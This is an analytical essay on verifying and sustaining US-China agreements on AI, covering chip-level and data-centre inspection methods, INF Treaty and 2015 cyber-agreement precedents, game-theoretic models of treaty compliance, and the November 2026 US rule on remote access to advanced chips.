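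Recognising a violation is difficult because a chip looks the same whether it is training a model or answering customers' questions. One remedy is to limit the connections between chips. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust the model, but when answering questions in text, they send very little outside a small group. Scher and Thiergart would therefore allow fast connections within groups of, for example, 128 chips and only slow ones between groups. Inspectors could check the cables without examining the software. The limit might block permitted work on images and video, which requires chips to exchange more data, and new training methods might get round it.

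MIRI's draft treaty would require owners to switch off their chips if inspectors can't establish that the chips comply with the rules, and inspectors would have to keep checking that they stay off. Scher and colleagues would let sensitive sites admit fewer foreign inspectors if they accept more automatic monitoring.

### Checking the work itself

Inspectors can check a training run by repeating parts of it. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a version meant to catch scientific fraud. The developer divides the run into short segments, saves a copy of the model at the start of each and records which data it used. It then publishes a digital fingerprint of these records, so it can't alter them later without anyone noticing. After that, a random number determines which segments the checker will repeat. If the checker starts from the saved copy, uses the recorded data and arrives at nearly the same model,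 the developer probably did what it claimed.

A checker can detect faking by repeating only a small sample of a run's segments. If a developer has faked 1 per cent of the segments in a very long run, a checker who repeats 300 chosen at random has about a 95 per cent chance of repeating at least one fake.

Even an honest run doesn't repeat exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. A checker therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a cheat can try to hide within them. *OVIG* (2026) sets the tolerance by experiment. It notes that mathematical proofs of correct training would avoid the problem, but still require too much computation for routine use on large models.

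Re-running declared work also does not reveal work the developer left out. To detect that, Baker and colleagues propose accounting for nearly all of a data centre's capacity. Sensors would measure how much power the chips used, and inspectors would compare this with the power the declared work should have needed.

How well this works depends on the size of the cap. A site with 10,000 chips provides a million chip-days in 100 days. If inspectors can account for all but 5 per cent of that time, 50,000 chip-days remain unexplained. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 2.9 million chip-days, so a state that cheated would have to use the unexplained time at 58 such sites. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs only 29,000 chip-days and could be hidden at one site. Imprecise sensors could therefore support a high cap, but not one as low as MIRI proposes.

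Devices that record network traffic could reduce the error. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a "Secure Gateway Device", which would capture the data moving through a group of chips so that both sides could later compare it with the declared work. The design is still schematic, and it doesn't deal with hidden data centres. Baker and colleagues warn that recording all the traffic would require redesigning hardware next to the chips, and that millions of chips might each need a device.

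Chips could in theory record what they run themselves and sign a statement of it. This would be the most precise method if the security held, but companies have a mixed record of protecting such features. Intel reported that 55 weaknesses were found in 2024 in its own versions and those of its competitor AMD. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw once the chip is made, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

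A separate small processor, sealed in a tamper-proof box with the chip, might be ready sooner. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to two years for development and another for production and installation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also describes systems in which a large run can't start until every party has approved it cryptographically. That would give Washington and Beijing a veto over each other's research, a much bigger concession than letting the other side check it.

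Estimates of how long this will take depend on how much governments are assumed to spend. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) estimates that states could verify rules for data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. But most of the 2026 work on these devices comes from researchers publishing designs, and neither government has announced a programme to build them.

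### People who know

A secret training project would depend on many employees keeping it secret. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to the first Gemini models. These lists leave out many who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues propose giving such employees regular private meetings with inspectors, rewards for reporting violations, and access to some of what their employer has declared. Interviews could also reveal violations by accident if colleagues gave conflicting accounts.

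These methods need no new hardware, but nobody knows how well they would work. A government could staff a secret project with a small, loyal group and watch them closely. A Chinese engineer who told American inspectors about a secret data centre would run an enormous personal risk, whatever the treaty promised. As AI takes over more of the research, a government will need fewer people to carry out a violation. Ordinary spying doesn't depend on the other side's consent, but a government may be unwilling to show the evidence it gathers that way.

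### The inspection record of the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the best-known case of two rivals letting each other's inspectors in. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them.

Inspectors first checked the declared numbers at each site, then watched the missiles being destroyed. After that, each side could make short-notice visits, up to 20 a year at first and ten a year towards the end. A team had to give 16 hours' notice before landing in the country and named the site after it arrived. Each side also stationed inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile factories. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk made a permitted long-range missile that resembled a banned one, so the Americans could X-ray containers as they left and open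 up to eight a year.

The treaty banned the missiles completely for both countries, so a single one was a violation. A cap on AI training would be harder to verify because AI chips have many legal uses.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001 after 13 years, although the treaty's missile ban had no end date. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. It later said that Russia had disguised what it was building by testing the missile at long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some other types, and at shorter range from a mobile one. The evidence came from American intelligence, and the United States kept much of it secret. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of its own violations, including placing missile-defence launchers in Romania that Russia said could fire cruise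 missiles. In January 2019 Russian officers showed foreign diplomats and military attachés the missile's container and gave its range as 480 kilometres. American officials did not attend, arguing that a static display could not show how far the missile could fly. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019.

The inspections confirmed the destruction of declared missiles and monitored one factory, as intended. They might well have missed the new missile even if they had continued, because a different company developed it. For AI, this suggests that the two sides should keep the right to inspect for as long as the limit applies, and extend it to undeclared sites. They would also need to agree beforehand what evidence one side must show the other. For unclear cases, Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps: a request for an explanation, then a closer investigation, and finally a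 temporary shutdown of the suspect chips.

### When checking becomes spying

Inspections can also make a country less safe. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason rivals so seldom limit their weapons. An agreement has to let each side see enough of the other's forces to detect cheating, but the same information may help it win a war or catch up. If no level of openness prevents cheating without creating this danger, the two sides will go on arming even though both would prefer to stop. One of their cases is Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq's suspicions about the UN weapons inspectors proved partly right when American officials acknowledged in 1999 that American spies had worked undercover in the inspection teams.

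The risk of allowing AI inspections depends on what inspectors look at. An enemy could use a list of data centres to choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the locations of nuclear bases and both survived. A model's weights are far more sensitive, because a country can still guard a base after disclosing its location but can't take back a copied model. The inspections that reveal most about compliance, such as re-running part of a training run, also bring inspectors closest to the weights and the training methods.

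Baker and colleagues propose a small computing centre that both sides control. The inspecting country would supply and operate the computers, so it could trust the results. The inspected country would control the building, the cables and everything people carried out. It would submit its code and weights, and ideally the centre would output only a "yes" or "no". Even many such answers would contain far too little information to copy a model of hundreds of gigabytes. A report of a few kilobytes would help inspectors understand a suspicious result, but could also reveal an important algorithm.

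UK AISI has tried a simpler, related idea with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. They used security features in existing chips to test a model confidentially. The pilot involved a friendly government and a willing company, and the same protections would be far harder to maintain if two intelligence services were trying to break them.

The country that is ahead, currently the United States, has more to lose from a leak. China also has reason to worry, because a full list of its chips would show how well American export controls were working and which smuggling routes had succeeded. The two countries could partly solve this problem by starting with the least revealing checks, such as counting chips at a few commercial data centres, and leaving out military sites and model weights until the verification equipment has withstood serious attacks. These early checks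 could support only a loose agreement, because they would not cover the places where cheating is most tempting.

### Promises that can barely be checked

A ban on publishing the weights of dangerous models is one of the easier commitments to verify, because the other side can see what is published. If a Chinese company releases a forbidden model, American testers can download it the same day.

A country's claim that it tests its models before release is harder to check. Each side could read the other's procedure and perhaps watch a test, but the developer might submit a weaker model than the one it uses. Security features in chips could confirm that the tested model is identical to the one in use. Inspectors would still have to judge whether the test was adequate, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) notes that AI abilities are advancing faster than the methods for testing them.

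Promises about secrecy and intentions are harder to verify. A government can't confirm that its rival guards model weights well without examining the defences it would have to defeat to steal them. It can't verify a promise not to steal, since a successful theft can go undetected. A ban on research into better algorithms would be hard to verify because a few people can do the work with modest computers. A ban on using AI to design biological weapons would be about as hard to verify as the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed that convention in 1972 and secretly ran the world's largest biological weapons programme for most of the next two decades.

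Human control over military decisions may be the hardest promise to verify. Biden and Xi affirmed it for nuclear weapons, and Trump and Xi reportedly extended it to other major operations. Counting weapons would not verify it, because a drone that waits for an officer's approval can have the same body, sensors and chips as one that doesn't, and a software update could turn the first into the second overnight. Foreign inspectors who examined the software closely enough to be sure would also learn how to defeat the weapon. Even if they found an approval step, they could not know whether the armed forces would keep it in a war.

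Each side could offer weaker evidence by publishing its rules, letting foreign officers watch an exercise, or keeping sealed records of who approved each strike and when. The digital fingerprints used for training runs could later show whether anyone had altered those records, but not whether they were true to begin with. A state would have most reason to open its records after a strike that had gone badly wrong, but its rival would be especially hard to convince then.

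## Why states keep or break such commitments

Inspections deter a government from cheating only if it would lose more from getting caught than it would gain before then. That depends on how quickly the other side finds out and responds, and on how much the government cares about the future. Game theorists study this trade-off with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose over and over whether to cooperate or cheat.

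### A promise as a repeated game

Suppose two governments have promised to restrict a dangerous kind of AI training. Each quarter, each government either keeps the promise or secretly breaks it, and its payoff for that quarter depends on what both did.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T (temptation) | Payoff for cheating while the other side keeps the promise | 5 |
| R (reward) | Payoff to each side when both keep it | 3 |
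| P (punishment) | Payoff to each side when both break it | 1 |
| S ("sucker's payoff") | Payoff for keeping it while the other side cheats | 0 |
| d (discount factor) | Value today of one unit of payoff next quarter, between 0 and 1 | Varies |
| k (delay) | Quarters before the other side detects a breach and answers it | Varies |

The American political scientist Robert Axelrod used these payoffs in his computer tournaments around 1980. They aren't estimates of anything in AI, and only the gaps between them matter.

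Suppose also that both governments follow a rule of permanent retaliation. Each keeps the promise until it discovers a breach, and then never keeps it again. An honest government gets R every quarter, which is worth R ÷ (1 − d) in today's terms. A cheat gets T for k quarters and P in every quarter after that, which is worth [T(1 − dᵏ) + P × dᵏ] ÷ (1 − d). Honesty pays at least as well as cheating if

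dᵏ ≥ (T − R) ÷ (T − P).

The right-hand side is what a cheat gains each quarter (T − R) divided by how far its payoff falls once the other side retaliates (T − P). With the payoffs in the table, it is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. If the other side retaliates after one quarter, a government will keep its promise as long as d is at least 0.5. If slow detection delays retaliation to four quarters, the government has to be much more patient, with d at least 0.84, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5.

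S doesn't appear in the condition, because the victim bears that loss. But it affects whether a government signs, since a four-quarter delay could leave an honest government with nothing for a year.

The discount factor also covers the chance that the arrangement will end for some unrelated reason, so a shaky relationship can undermine a promise that both sides would otherwise have kept. Suppose a government would normally value next quarter's payoff at 95 per cent of today's, but sees a 10 per cent chance that a new president or a quarrel over Taiwan will end the arrangement first. Its d is then 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, which is just above the threshold for a four-quarter delay. If the chance rises to 15 per cent, d falls to 0.81 and the government does better by cheating.

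Real governments rarely retaliate for ever, so to deter cheating, their retaliation has to last longer than the cheating went undetected. With these payoffs, a cheating state gains 2 in each quarter before discovery and loses 2 in each quarter of retaliation. A year of retaliation for a year of cheating would therefore not deter a state that prefers gains now to losses later. Two years of retaliation would be enough if d were at least 0.89.

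### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that the game goes on after a breach. Many people in both capitals suspect that a large enough lead in AI would end it, because the winner could ignore any retaliation. Let w be the chance that a cheat builds such a lead before anybody catches it, and suppose that it then gets T for good. The condition becomes

dᵏ ≥ (T − R) ÷ [(1 − w)(T − P)].

If w is 0.2, the patience required with a four-quarter delay rises from 0.84 to 0.89. If w is 0.5, it reaches 1, and no amount of patience is enough. Nobody has shown that a decisive lead is possible, and Chinese developers have so far caught up with each American advance within months. But leaders act on what they believe, and Trump has said that whoever wins in AI wins altogether.

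A fixed end date causes a similar problem. If both governments expect the race to be over by 2030, neither has to fear retaliation after that, so both will be tempted to cheat in the final quarter. Knowing this, each has less reason to be honest in the quarter before, and so on back to the start.

The governments may also disagree about who is ahead. Mutual restraint is worth less to the government that is behind because it preserves the gap. If that government's payoff from mutual restraint, R, is 2 instead of 3, the right-hand side rises to 0.75 and the threshold for a four-quarter delay rises to 0.93. An agreement holds only if each government meets its own threshold, and a government that believes it is about to overtake its rival will value restraint even less.

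Neither side can be certain that it has seen a breach, because a sudden improvement in a rival's models could come from a forbidden training run or from a better algorithm. If each quarter brings a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of getting through five years without one is only about 36 per cent, and under a policy of permanent retaliation a single false alarm would end the agreement. Forgiving apparent breaches would help the agreement survive such mistakes, but it would also reduce the penalty for cheating.

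Treating each country as a single player is probably the assumption that fits AI worst. A laboratory that skips a test keeps the profit, while its whole country bears the retaliation. Spy agencies and trade ministries also have their own aims, and a president may learn what they have done only when the other side complains.

### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

The United States and China tested a commitment of this kind in September 2015, when Obama and Xi agreed to stop stealing business secrets through computer networks. The theft was highly profitable, hard to detect and partly carried out by people outside the government. Nine days before the announcement, Obama had called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*.

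Under the central clause, published in the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither the US nor the Chinese government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Both could go on spying for national security because the clause covered only theft with this commercial intent. The word "knowingly" also let a government deny responsibility for hackers it claimed not to control.

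The other clauses dealt with procedure. The two sides promised to respond promptly to requests for information about malicious cyber activity, to help with investigations, and to provide updates on the results. Ministers would review the quality of the responses twice a year, and the two sides would use a hotline to address disputes about them. A group of senior experts would discuss wider rules for states. The text did not provide for inspections or penalties.

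Obama himself added the threat of a penalty. When he announced the deal, he said the United States would keep using "all of the tools at our disposal" to protect its companies (Obama administration, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). His officials had been preparing sanctions. China also got something in return, at least on paper, which was an American commitment to encourage exports of commercial high technology to civilian users in China (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States*, 2015).

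### Did the hacking stop?

Nine months later, the American security company FireEye published the best-known evidence, *Redline Drawn* (2016). FireEye reviewed the activity since early 2013 of 72 groups that it suspected of working in China or for Chinese interests. It counted 262 successful break-ins, 182 at organisations in the United States and 80 at targets in 25 other countries. The monthly number of active break-ins fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Security executives and government advisers concluded that China "appears to be abiding" by its pledge, according to a Reuters story that Fortune ran as *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

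But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The table sets out the main explanations.

| Explanation | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement | Break-ins stayed rare afterwards | The decline began more than a year earlier |
| American pressure | Charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014; an order allowing sanctions in April 2015 | Fits the timing, but nobody outside knows why Chinese leaders acted |
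| Public exposure | A 2013 report traced years of theft to a Chinese army unit | The decline started over a year later |
| Xi's reforms | Central control of military hackers; a campaign against officers who used state resources for themselves | The main military reorganisation came only in December 2015 |
| Better hiding or new targets | Analysts see only part of the activity; some groups turned to Russia and Asia | FireEye found no coordinated change of methods |

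FireEye credited the reforms, the exposure and the American pressure together, and treated the agreement as one event among many. That seems fair. The threat of sanctions probably explains why Xi signed when he did. The agreement may have given him a dignified way to rein in hackers who were becoming a nuisance to him too.

It is also unclear whether anyone broke the promise in the first months. FireEye described ten intrusions into companies from late 2015 to mid-2016, including four at firms that made semiconductors or chemicals used to make them, but did not report seeing trade secrets leave any of the networks. In some cases the hackers were interested in navigation technology, which has both military and commercial uses, so even a proven theft of it might have fallen outside the agreement.

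American officials later made firmer accusations. In November 2017 the Justice Department charged three people from a Chinese security company with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the navigation company Trimble, though it did not accuse the Chinese government. A year later, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, publicly said China was violating the 2015 agreement, and the US trade representative's office found that state-backed theft had continued. In December 2018 prosecutors charged two men, alleging that they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security in a long hacking campaign against technology companies. American officials said the campaign broke Xi's promise, but China denied this.

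Joyce's accusation came about 38 months after the announcement. If a breach began soon after the signing and went unanswered until then, k was about 13 quarters and the threshold for d was 0.95. The United States probably knew earlier, but that doesn't shorten k, which counts the time until a state responds to the breach.

The eventual US response was also unclear. In 2018 the Trump administration imposed tariffs on Chinese goods over hacking, forced technology transfer and other complaints, so Beijing couldn't tell how much relief it would get for ending the hacking alone. The ministers' reviews had meanwhile lapsed. Three took place by the end of 2016, and a successor dialogue met once, in October 2017, when both sides reaffirmed the promise.

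FireEye's most useful point for AI may be its doubt about whether the state directed all 72 groups to the same degree. The groups included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and possibly criminals. A government that promises to restrain its AI developers might also control some less than others, though developers would be easier to locate than these groups.

### Breaking off talks over Taiwan

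Some commitments fail without either side cheating. In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded on 5 August by cancelling three sets of military talks with the United States and suspending cooperation on climate, drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants. Climate talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in Bali that November. Defence officials did not hold their regular policy talks again until January 2024, and the maritime safety talks resumed that April.

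On 17 July 2024 China suspended talks with the United States on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. Only one round had taken place, in November 2023. Beijing argued that Washington couldn't damage what China considers a core interest and expect cooperation on other subjects to continue. To Washington, China seemed to be refusing to discuss nuclear accidents in order to make a point about a different issue.

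The United States has done the same on a smaller scale. In February 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing because a Chinese balloon was flying over American territory.

In the model, these suspensions lower d for both sides. Washington could keep every promise about AI and still lose the dialogue because of a speech or an arms sale. Beijing also seems to suspend the talks it thinks Washington wants more, which is a reason for American officials not to look too eager. There is no sign that Beijing included the AI talks in either suspension, but they didn't exist in 2022, and in 2024 the two sides had met once and produced nothing to suspend.

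A promise can outlast the talks around it. Four months after China suspended the nuclear talks, Xi joined Biden in affirming human control over nuclear weapons. SALT II, a Cold War treaty limiting long-range nuclear forces, is a stronger example. President Carter asked the Senate to put it aside in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and it never took effect. Both governments still broadly kept to its limits until 1986, because each preferred them to an unlimited build-up by the other. When each side has its own reasons to keep a promise, the promise can survive a breakdown in relations that could end a dialogue.

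### The chip rule of November 2026

Export controls are Washington's strongest leverage over Chinese AI. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on the remote use of advanced chips. It took effect on the day of the meeting (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

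Chinese companies could not legally buy the best American chips, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of the chips as a result. Under a new US rule, advanced chips sent anywhere in the world need a licence if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that sells more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Most shipments of such chips to those four countries and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the customer is American. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, which gives them until mid-February 2027.

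The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed H100s reach in large training runs, 750 of them would take roughly two years to train a model the size of GPT-4. The rule therefore works somewhat like a cap on training compute that one country has unilaterally imposed on the other.

Chinese companies had a lot to lose. The Institute for Progress had expected nearly a third of China's advanced computing power to come from rented foreign data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* in The Straits Times.

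China protested the next day. Its Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, in a statement printed in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

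China's actions were milder. China, which makes 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, had suspended a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The ban would have returned automatically when the suspension ended on 27 November, but on 24 November the Commerce Ministry extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, when the rest of the trade truce also ends. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that Beijing was keeping the truce separate from the chip dispute while retaining a "re-escalation switch".

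Anews reported that by early December China was proposing its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data.

### When leverage works

Pressure on a country makes its promise more secure only if the pressure depends on whether the country keeps that promise. The table shows this with the model's payoffs for the country under pressure.

| Policy | T, R, P | Minimum d for a four-quarter delay |
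|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 5, 3, 1 | 0.84 |
| Sanctions whatever the country does | 4, 2, 0 | 0.84 |
| Sanctions only after a discovered breach | 5, 3, −1 | 0.76 |
| A reward for as long as both sides keep the promise | 5, 4, 1 | 0.71 |

Unconditional sanctions hurt a country just as much when it keeps its commitments as when it breaks them, so they don't change its choice. The November rule looks like one of these. BIS presented it as closing a loophole in existing controls. It also followed the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections and a scandal that had led Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia and the best-known opponent of chip controls, to resign for a time. None of this concerned whether China was keeping a promise about AI safety, so China could not have avoided the rule by behaving better.

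Washington could still make the rule conditional, since BIS decides on licences case by case. For instance, it could approve more rentals for Chinese developers that allow outside safety tests. But Chinese negotiators would have reason to doubt the offer, because BIS could presumably reinterpret a concession as it has reinterpreted its own rules. It had earlier advised that supplying computing power was not subject to export controls, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), but it now maintains that its 2023 rules already banned these rentals, National Law Review notes.

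Trump may also be unable to keep such a commitment. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and Guo Shan of the consultancy Hutong Research said that Trump's room to keep his promises had shrunk, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

Washington's leverage from chip exports is also weakening. Alibaba is training its next main model on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's, according to Anews. United Daily News reported that Bessent told CNBC China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could still buy under licence, because it was building its own chip industry. He thought that industry was several years behind. The more Chinese chips replace American ones, the less Washington can offer or withhold. It would also find it harder to count China's chips if the two sides ever agreed on a limit.

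### Should AI safety be tied to trade?

Linkage can mean either that the governments discuss AI and trade in the same meetings, as they have done since September, or that they exchange a concession on one for a concession on the other.

Holding the AI dialogue within meetings on other subjects gives it some protection, and in November it survived a serious shock, the chip rule. Three days after the rule, Xi received Trump with unusual warmth and both sides pledged more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese readout described in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. If the AI dialogue had stood alone, Beijing could have cancelled it with almost no harm to its own interests, as it did with the nuclear talks in 2024.

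On 18 November, Bloomberg predicted that the chip dispute might affect the coming AI talks, in a story carried by The Straits Times as *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. There is still no public sign that the round due that month took place, though the dispute may not be the reason. But the American side had made its own task harder. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the chip rule, and Bessent, who runs the Treasury, also leads the American side of the AI dialogue. He pushed the rule through himself, according to a Politico report cited in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. He knows what he could trade away, but his Chinese counterparts may wonder whether talks about safety are another way of holding China back.

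Trading concessions on one issue for concessions on another puts an agreement at more risk than discussing both issues at the same meeting. If China accepted safety tests in return for chips, it could threaten to stop testing whenever it wanted more chips. American officials who oppose selling chips to China would then have a reason to attack the safety agreement too. The 2015 package had a mild version of this problem. It included a promise about hacking and another about technology exports, and three years later each government accused the other of bad faith on its promise.

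Promises that would heavily restrict a country, such as a limit on training, are better suited to bargaining, because neither side is likely to make them without getting something in return. An incident channel or an exchange of test procedures already benefits both sides. The governments could keep discussing those in the trade meetings but state in writing that the duty officers and technical staff will stay in contact if the trade talks stop. China could still break off that contact, but it would have to do so deliberately.

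### Does an American lead help?

Supporters of a large American lead argue that it makes an agreement safer to sign. If the United States is two years ahead and needs a year to detect cheating, it will still be ahead when it finds out, but with a six-month lead it would already have fallen behind. A leader also gains less from cheating, has technology to offer, and can threaten to extend its lead if the talks fail.

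The opposite view is that a large lead removes the reason to talk. The leader sees little need to make concessions to restrain a weaker rival, and the weaker side won't sign a document that keeps it in second place. Bessent said after Shenzhen that keeping American laboratories in front was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, United Daily News reported. Someone who believes that will rely on the laboratories before turning to negotiation.

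McGuire told the panel covered by VOA that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. This gap may give China reason to wait for better terms and the United States reason to fear losing its lead during any pause.

The United States and the Soviet Union reached some nuclear agreements but not others while their forces were unequal. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy but wanted to keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union refused and tested a bomb three years later. Talks on limiting long-range missiles began only in 1969, when Soviet forces were approaching the size of American ones. But in 1963 the two countries and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, although the United States had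 several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. The ban left that advantage intact and addressed radioactive fallout, which both populations feared. For the same reason, unequal states can probably agree on AI accidents and criminal misuse. A cap on development, however, would directly affect who is ahead, and China has little reason to accept one while it expects to close the gap with the United States.
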